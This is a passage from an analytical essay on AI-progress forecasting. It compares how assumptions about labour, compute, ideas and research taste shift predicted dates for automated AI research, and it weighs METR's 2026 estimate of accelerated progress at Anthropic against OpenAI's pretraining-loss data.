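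In a model built around compute, changing the assumption about how fast researchers find better algorithms moved the date by ten years. The AI Futures Project thinks compute also grew faster than Davidson expected, which would bring the date forward further.

### Ten times the labour with the same chips

The choice of constraint has a much larger effect on speedups. The last column of the table shows how much software research speeds up if AI makes research labour ten times as fast overnight but the company has the same chips for experiments. The other two columns cover cases in which AI speeds up only some tasks and people do the rest at their old pace.

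| How research output depends on labour | Half the tasks 10 times as fast | 90% of tasks 10 times as fast | All tasks 10 times as fast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only labour counts | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 1.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| CES, equal weights, ρ of −0.4 between labour and compute | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Labour exponent of 0.25 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The first row also gives the gain in labour itself. By Amdahl's law, labour grows only 1.8-fold if AI speeds up half the tasks, so the choice of production function makes little difference. Results in the first column range from 1.2 to 1.8, compared with 1.8 to 10 in the last. A chip shortage limits how much a company gains from extra labour, so disputes about compute matter most once agents can do nearly everything and there is much more labour to use.

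The 1.8-fold increase in output assumes that researchers keep the same mix of work. In its July analysis of merged code, METR (2026) instead used a Cobb-Douglas function for coding and other work, which lets researchers do more coding when it becomes faster. A tenfold coding speedup then raises output 3.2-fold for someone who used to spend half her time coding. With equal weights on labour and compute, software research would go 1.8 times as fast instead of 1.3.

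Part of the gap between the second and fourth rows comes from a difference in units. An exponent of 0.25 is within Kwa's range, but he applies it to the number of workers, not their speed. The AI Futures Model's square-root rule treats making everyone ten times as fast as equivalent to having 100 times as many workers. An exponent of 0.25 then gives a speedup of 3.2, the same as in the Cobb-Douglas row. Two forecasters who agree about how research works could therefore quote 1.8 and 3.2 if one applies the exponent to speed and the other to the number of workers.

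However, estimates of ρ differ, and this changes the predicted speedup. At the AI Futures Model's median of −0.15, the tenfold case gives a speedup of 2.9. The two main estimates in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* imply a speedup of 4.6 if raw compute is the relevant input, and no speedup if near-frontier experiments are.

These figures apply only to software, which is one part of effective compute, so the speedup in AI progress is smaller. Kwa's growth rates are fivefold a year for software efficiency and 2.6-fold for compute. Their natural logarithms are 1.61 and 0.96, which add up to 2.57. If software improves 3.2 times as fast, as in the Cobb-Douglas result, its term rises to about 5.1 and the total to about 6.1. Effective compute then grows about 2.4 times as fast (6.1 / 2.57), and a year's progress takes five months.

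Applying the same conversion to the whole last column gives a range from 1.5 to 6.6. The conversion assumes that the company's training runs keep growing at their usual rate even though its experiments get no extra chips. If training compute stopped growing too, all the progress would come from software, and the 3.2-fold speedup would make effective compute grow only about twice as fast as before.

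Diminishing returns then gradually lower the growth rate towards its starting level unless AI keeps adding labour or improving research taste, or the company gets more chips.

### Why one forecast moved by five years

The AI Futures Project's comparison of its two models is the best real example of how these choices change a date. With Lifland's median parameters, the *AI 2027* model predicts a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grow superexponentially. The December 2025 model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes the five-year difference roughly as follows.

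| Change to the model | Delay | Constraint involved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder arrives | 2 years | Ideas and autonomy |
| Experiment compute becomes an input to software progress | 1 year | Compute |
| The leading company's compute and staff grow more slowly | 1 year | Compute and human labour |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year | Autonomy |

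The two-year item has two parts. The older model assumed, without the group realising it, that improvements never get harder to find. Under that assumption, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast forever.

The older model also overestimated how much AI short of a superhuman coder would speed up research. The bug in its interpolation explains only half of this difference. The other half came from a deliberate assumption that AI halfway to a superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute would also be halfway there in the logarithm of its research speedup. In the new model, most of the speedup arrives later, so AI does less to accelerate the development of its successor.

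The older model belongs in the first row of the tenfold-labour table because labour was its only input to software progress. Adding experiment compute was a basic change, but it delayed the forecast by only a year because AI supplies fairly little extra labour before coding is automated, and a shortage of chips matters least during that period.

Little of the shift came from new measurements, and the group says better modelling changed its views more. About 0.6 years of the last item reflects 80% time horizons that had grown more slowly than the older model's median parameters implied. The group compared only 80% horizons, so it left out the strong result at 50% of Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model.

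The split is approximate because the changes probably interact. A weaker boost from AI causes a longer delay when compute is also growing slowly, so making the corrections in a different order could give different shares. The gap also depends on the older model's starting assumption. If time horizons grow exponentially, that model predicts September 2028 and the gap shrinks to three and a quarter years. The reduction of 20 months is nearly as large as the largest item in the table.

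New evidence and methods later moved the forecasts about two years earlier, reversing much of the delay, even though the model now included the constraints that its predecessor had left out. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved from mid-2032 to January 2030. Kokotajlo's earlier median was late 2029, according to the AI Futures Project's April update, and by August it was November 2027.

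### Choices that move the date and choices that move takeoff

The predicted date depends mainly on how far AI is from the milestone and how fast it is getting closer. The relevant inputs are the time horizon an Automated Coder needs, today's coding uplift, the compute requirement, and the growth rates of compute and software. When Kokotajlo replaced superexponential growth in time horizons with exponential growth in December 2025, his date for the Automated Coder moved five years later. When he also used the recent doubling time of about four months, the date moved earlier again, to 2030. The two changes to the time-horizon trend nearly cancelled out, and neither concerned how well labour substitutes for compute.

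Substitution between labour and compute matters less for the date because chips and labour both keep growing until then. Kwa found that in simulations that reach 99% automation around 2035, each human or AI coder has about as much compute as today. In those that get there around 2030, each coder has much less, because automation adds labour faster than the company can add chips. He notes that the balance between labour and compute affects the fastest simulations most. Forecasters who expect automation sooner therefore have more reason to worry about scarce compute.

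Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from doing some of the research to doing all of it and then to superintelligence. Its predicted speed depends more on what happens when labour becomes abundant. The important choices are the substitution parameter ρ between labour and compute, how fast ideas get harder to find, and how quickly research taste improves. The last of these was the main reason the AI Futures Project's takeoff forecast became slower as its predicted date moved later. Its December model gave a 38% chance that the step from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be as fast as the older model's median.

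The assumption about chip supply also changes the spread of takeoff forecasts. The older model held compute fixed after coding was automated, so progress tended either to accelerate sharply or to stall. The December model lets the supply of chips grow, which makes both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely. The group thought the model still underestimated the probability of takeoffs of under ten years, because it left out AI's help with designing and making chips.

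Some choices change both the predicted date of full automation and the speed of takeoff. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), a post on the lessons of his report, Davidson considers a median requirement of 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36. The lower figure brings full automation forward by about a decade. It also raises from 50% to 70% his probability that AI will go from performing 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks to performing all of them in less than three years.

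Other choices move the dates and speedups in opposite directions. Davidson thinks the gap in difficulty between those two levels is probably the biggest influence on takeoff speed. In his model, if the requirement for full automation stays the same, narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delays full automation by three years.

In the AI Futures Model, early dates and fast takeoffs tend to go together. In 35% of the simulations with a superhuman coder in 2027, but only 17% of all simulations, better research taste alone would make each doubling of research speed take less than about 70% as long as the one before. The ratio in the *AI 2027* model is roughly 70%. Early dates and fast takeoffs go together partly because a parameter that makes automation more powerful does so both before and after the superhuman coder arrives. But the developers also built in a correlation between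 progress in coding and progress in taste, so the pattern results partly from an assumption.

Kokotajlo doubts that later automation means a slower takeoff. He suggests that takeoff could be extremely fast if automation came late, because companies would have accumulated vast amounts of compute by then, and the first methods to work would probably use it inefficiently, leaving automated researchers many easy improvements to make. On the other hand, the supply of chips would probably be growing more slowly by that time, which lengthens takeoff in his group's model. Because these effects work in opposite directions, a late date is weak evidence for a slow takeoff.

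## What measured acceleration at AI companies says about each constraint

Until late 2026, forecasters had little evidence of how much AI was speeding up AI research except staff's guesses about their own productivity. In November, METR estimated the pace of progress at Anthropic from the company's internal records, and OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text after the first stage of training. These measurements are a test of the forecasting models because the pace a forecaster should expect for 2026 depends on which input they think is scarce.

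### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They wouldn't have been surprised by a pace 1.3 or 3 times the old one. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the team wasn't unanimous. The team also didn't try the unreleased models.

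The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the other assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

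Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Outsiders can't check the rest of the case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that could help other developers speed up. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

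Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In August it said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document had a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators. Both estimates relied on Anthropic's data, so METR's figure doesn't independently confirm Anthropic's.

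METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and one researcher favoured a different explanation, which the company redacted.

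### Other explanations for the steeper trend

Results from public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with progress otherwise continuing at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. They are evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but when dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, fitted a jump and a steeper slope together, the slope after Mythos was only 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. On this reading, progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and reached double the old rate only recently. There are too few models to choose between the fits with much confidence.

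A more serious objection is that Anthropic's slope may have steepened simply because the company started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. A late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) points out that OpenAI's ECI trend also roughly doubled in slope in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that change to AI doing research, since agents weren't good enough. Anthropic's trend showed no such break until late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

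This fits METR's view that factors other than AI were important at first. But OpenAI's experience shows that a change in training methods can keep the trend steep for more than a year without much help from AI. METR could answer this only with its evidence about what was driving progress by October 2026, most of which Anthropic redacted. The 80% figure is therefore the weakest of METR's main numbers, though METR had seen data on both pretraining and reinforcement learning when it made the estimate.

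### Working backwards from progress to labour

Cotra estimates that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers about tenfold. Each step of that calculation depends on assumptions about Anthropic.

She estimates software progress from overall progress by assuming that training compute kept growing at its usual rate. She also assumes that a point on Anthropic's index still represents the same gain in effective compute. If reinforcement learning is especially well suited to the index's benchmarks, software progress has sped up by less than she estimates.

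To get from software to labour, she assumes that labour and experiment compute combine in Cobb-Douglas form with equal weights, and that experiment compute stayed on trend. This gives her an uplift of 4 to 9 before diminishing returns.

The table shows how the required uplift changes if experiment compute is a tighter constraint. It uses Kwa's growth rates for software and training compute and leaves out diminishing returns. The middle column is close to the AI contribution implied by METR's figures, since attributing 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration to AI gives about a 1.7-fold acceleration.

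| How labour and experiment compute combine | Labour uplift for 1.4 times the pace | For 1.7 times | For 2 times |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cobb-Douglas, equal weights | 2.7 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| ρ of −0.15, equal weights | 2.8 | 4.9 | 7.9 |
| ρ of −0.4, equal weights | 3.0 | 6.2 | 12 |
| ρ of −1, equal weights | 4.5 | Impossible | Impossible |
| Cobb-Douglas, two-thirds weight on compute | 4.4 | 9.5 | 17 |
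| ρ of −0.4, two-thirds weight on compute | 6.9 | 43 | 1,900 |

With a ρ of −1 and equal weights, extra labour can at most double the pace of software research, but that pace would have to rise 2.6-fold to double overall progress. So if AI labour alone doubled Anthropic's overall progress, the strictest versions of the compute constraint are wrong. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, rules out far fewer versions.

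Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. After four months at the faster pace, software is about 2.4 times as efficient as it would otherwise have been. With a β of 0.3, the lowest value in Kwa's range, keeping up that pace takes about 1.7 times as much labour. This raises the required uplift from 6.7 to about 11, close to her rough figure of 10. A full year at the faster pace, or a β of 1, would raise it above 30. Her figure therefore seems to hold only if β is low and AI has driven the acceleration for only a few months.

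### How much faster Anthropic's researchers are

In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast in October, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treats this as very loose evidence. The match doesn't confirm Cotra's assumptions, because a ρ of −0.4 with no diminishing returns also gives 12.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first accepted METR's findings and then changed his mind, partly because of what such numbers imply. Under the square-root rule, making researchers seven times as fast is worth as much as having 49 times as many of them. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its research staff to losing its AI. By the same reasoning, it should also prefer losing 91% of its experiment compute to losing its AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree with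 either.

OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median researcher would give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's compute. Tadepalli calculates that both answers imply an uplift of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%.

The question is a good one because it has people compare AI with something whose value they know. But it measures the gain over GPT-5.2 rather than over having no AI, and it is about a different company. The gain over an earlier model is still roughly the right measure for explaining why progress sped up during 2026. Tadepalli himself expects the true uplift to be somewhat higher than 1.3.

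METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports an experiment that doesn't rely on self-reports. Researchers randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what the others did in eight, a speedup of 1.8. If Opus 4.6 had already doubled their speed, the total uplift would be 3.6, well below 12. The pilot tested only one task, which is unusually easy to score, so it can't rule out larger gains elsewhere, but it makes an uplift of 1.3 look low for this kind of work.

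Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind, which caught up with its competitors on public benchmarks even though he had thought its internal models were weaker. If AI help were decisive, the company with the best internal models should have widened its lead. This is weak evidence, because nobody outside these companies knows how far apart their internal models are.

### Extra chips for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Tadepalli notes that it didn't rule out faster growth in experiment compute. A company whose researchers suddenly become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because running more experiments takes more compute. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

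His calculation uses a formula from Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With labour unchanged, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend makes overall progress 1.24 times as fast. It also lowers the labour uplift needed to double the pace of progress from 5.7 to 3.2. If Anthropic raised experiment compute by the same factor as labour, an uplift of 2.6 would be enough. Uplifts of 3.2 or 2.6 are much easier to believe than 10 or 12.

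A follow-up, *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), assumes that Anthropic did raise the two together and finds that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. Barlark's summary of the post, *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), gives the split as 44% for AI, 36% for research compute and 20% for METR's other factors. The result assumes that each extra chip costs as much as the last. For AI to account for the combined 80%, the cost of additional compute would have to rise about 2.5-fold with every doubling.

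Costs might well rise steeply as a company expands its experiment compute. According to Epoch AI's figures for 2024, OpenAI used nine-tenths of its research and development compute for purposes other than final training runs, so cancelling those runs would have let it increase the rest by only 11%. Anthropic would probably have had to buy chips faster than planned or serve fewer customers to double its experiment compute. Still, some increase above trend seems likely, though no public figures show how large it was.

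Part of this dispute is about how to divide credit for the gain between AI and extra chips. The chips may have been useful only because AI let researchers write more experiments, in which case METR could reasonably credit AI with the whole gain. As long as Anthropic can keep buying chips, the split has little effect on when research is automated. It matters more for forecasts of a software intelligence explosion, in which compute is fixed. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 3.2 with experiment compute on trend gives 1.6 times the old pace instead of 2.

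### A test for the AI Futures Model

Lifland and colleagues conclude from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by then was below 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's. By this estimate, the speedup was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which many readers had considered too fast.

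Kokotajlo's August estimates imply that AI made coding about 2.5 times as fast in November. By a rough calculation, with equal weights on labour and compute and a ρ of −0.15, this makes overall progress only about 1.35 times as fast. To reach 1.7, coding would have to be about five times as fast, or AI would also have to be improving the choice of experiments.

The forecasters considered changes to the model's parameters and structure, but reached no strong conclusion about why it was wrong. One of their leading explanations involves coding in the period just before the Automated Coder. This would fit with the largest correction to the older *AI 2027* model, which reduced how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder arrives, and may have reduced it too much.

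How badly the model failed depends on whether the 1.7 figure is right. If the 1.4-fold estimate for all developers is closer to the truth and AI explains 80% of it, AI's contribution is 1.3. That is about what Kokotajlo's parameters imply. It is also at the top of the 1.15 to 1.3 range that Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

Lifland and colleagues then made new forecasts of the Superhuman AI Researcher by several methods.

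| Method | What the forecasters extend | Predicted date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research taste | The recent growth of AI's research taste, with no further speedup | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The growing amount of software speedup that each ECI point brings | July or December 2027 |
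| Davidson's toy model | A feedback loop strong enough for a software intelligence explosion | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations in which AI's speedup is 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Anthropic's automation record is a graph of the percentage of research and development tasks at each of several levels of automation. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates from it that Claude will lead internal research by mid-2027 and that this research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's forecast doesn't depend on a theory of compute or ideas, but it assumes that the last tasks will be about as easy to automate as the recent ones.

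The method based on uplift per ECI point gives two dates, depending on what is assumed about past uplift. If staff's reports of their uplift are accurate, the date is December 2027. If AI was giving no meaningful help a year earlier, all of its present speedup arrived within twelve months, and the date moves to July. Davidson's toy model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but it assumes that a software intelligence explosion is possible, and the growth models disagree about that.

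Filtering keeps only the small fraction of simulations that match METR's figure. The filtered model gives the earliest date because AI already has the research taste of a median researcher in the typical remaining simulation, and because the model allows for further speedup from automation. When the forecasters also required a speedup of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates became later, since that implies slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations. If the model missed METR's figure because of its structure, choosing its most extreme simulations won't fix that.

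All of the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo expected it soonest, giving a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. The methods give fairly similar dates, but most of them depend on data from Anthropic, so an error in METR's assessment of that one company could move several of the dates at once. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of reactions to the new forecasts, agrees that the dates should move earlier but puts the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

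### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's data measure pretraining loss, which is narrower than ECI. Pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, after pretraining but before reinforcement learning. The company used a fixed sample of its own code to test 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. On this fit, loss fell more in the nine months after February 2026 than in the three years before.

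Other ways of fitting the trend give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The break could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that Toby Ord worries the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break.

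The record is consistent with AI having done little of the work. Loss hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could apply those accumulated ideas and use chips it previously couldn't use well, which would make loss fall steeply without any automated research.

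Anthropic's data give this explanation some support. The company published a loss curve in December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Its loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve. METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. A company's curve would bend more if its progress had stalled and then recovered. The two companies measured loss on different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable.

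Catching up probably explains much of OpenAI's break, with both human ideas and compute contributing. AI may have helped too, but the loss record can't show how much, because it doesn't separate the effects of larger training runs from those of better methods. METR's finding that training compute didn't cause the acceleration applies only to Anthropic.

Loss is also a poor guide to how fast AI is progressing overall. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but capability (ECI) scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. At 15 ECI points a year, the gain amounts to about a year and a half of progress that loss doesn't measure.

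The reverse happened in 2026, when OpenAI's loss fell sharply but neither ECI nor METR's own capability index showed a matching change in trend. Three METR researchers hypothesize in a lightly reviewed note that models differ in how well they use longer answers, so benchmark scores can rise while loss barely changes, or rise at a steady rate while loss drops. If they are right, loss falling seven times as fast doesn't mean that AI capabilities or research are advancing seven times as fast.

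### Which links in the feedback loop look stronger

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each link in the feedback loop. More capable AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research, which in turn produces more capable AI. Problems with autonomy would weaken the first link, problems with compute the second, and problems with ideas the third.

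He changed his mind most about how much labour AI supplies, because a moderate rise in ECI seems to have increased it greatly, even before agents could do the work alone. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training, although staff described "signs of life". Limited autonomy evidently doesn't prevent AI from speeding up research. Naam finds that agents' time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks, which is consistent with a speedup if people divide the work and check the results. Autonomy may still determine when a company can do without its researchers, as the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires.

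Davidson argues that extra labour has already doubled progress, so the strong views about compute bottlenecks he has heard from economists must be wrong. This assumes that experiment compute stayed on trend, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic gave its researchers many more chips, the doubling is compatible with a fairly low ρ. Davidson also finds it plausible that compute will become a tighter constraint later, or that many new algorithms work only at larger scale.

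*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. However, Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. One Anthropic researcher described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", and no longer on code.

The speedup suggests that returns to research are high, whether or not AI caused it. If AI supplied the extra labour, any increase in the difficulty of finding ideas has been too small to cancel it out. If AI didn't, ordinary research inputs produced more progress than expected, for example through reinforcement learning. Davidson says anyone who doubts AI's role should raise their estimate of the returns to research instead. In either case, returns may not stay high, since a discovery as productive as reinforcement learning may not happen every year.

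Judgement about what to work on could also improve more slowly than the skills that benchmarks measure. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the research-taste forecast by splitting taste into two kinds. The first is judging whether a result from a small experiment will hold at large scale, which researchers can check. The second is judging whether the measured improvement is worth having, which is much harder to check. AI surpasses top human experts at virtually all tasks in June 2027 if both kinds improve at the AI Futures Project's rate, or in February 2029 if the second improves a sixth as fast.

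Lifland and colleagues give that milestone a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli objects that METR's findings cover only AI research, and that AI might need data from other fields before it could surpass experts in those fields. Davidson, who is also less optimistic than Lifland's group, thinks the findings make accelerating progress more likely but that it "still could go either way". He expects automated research to make progress two to three times as fast even if the feedback loop is weak.
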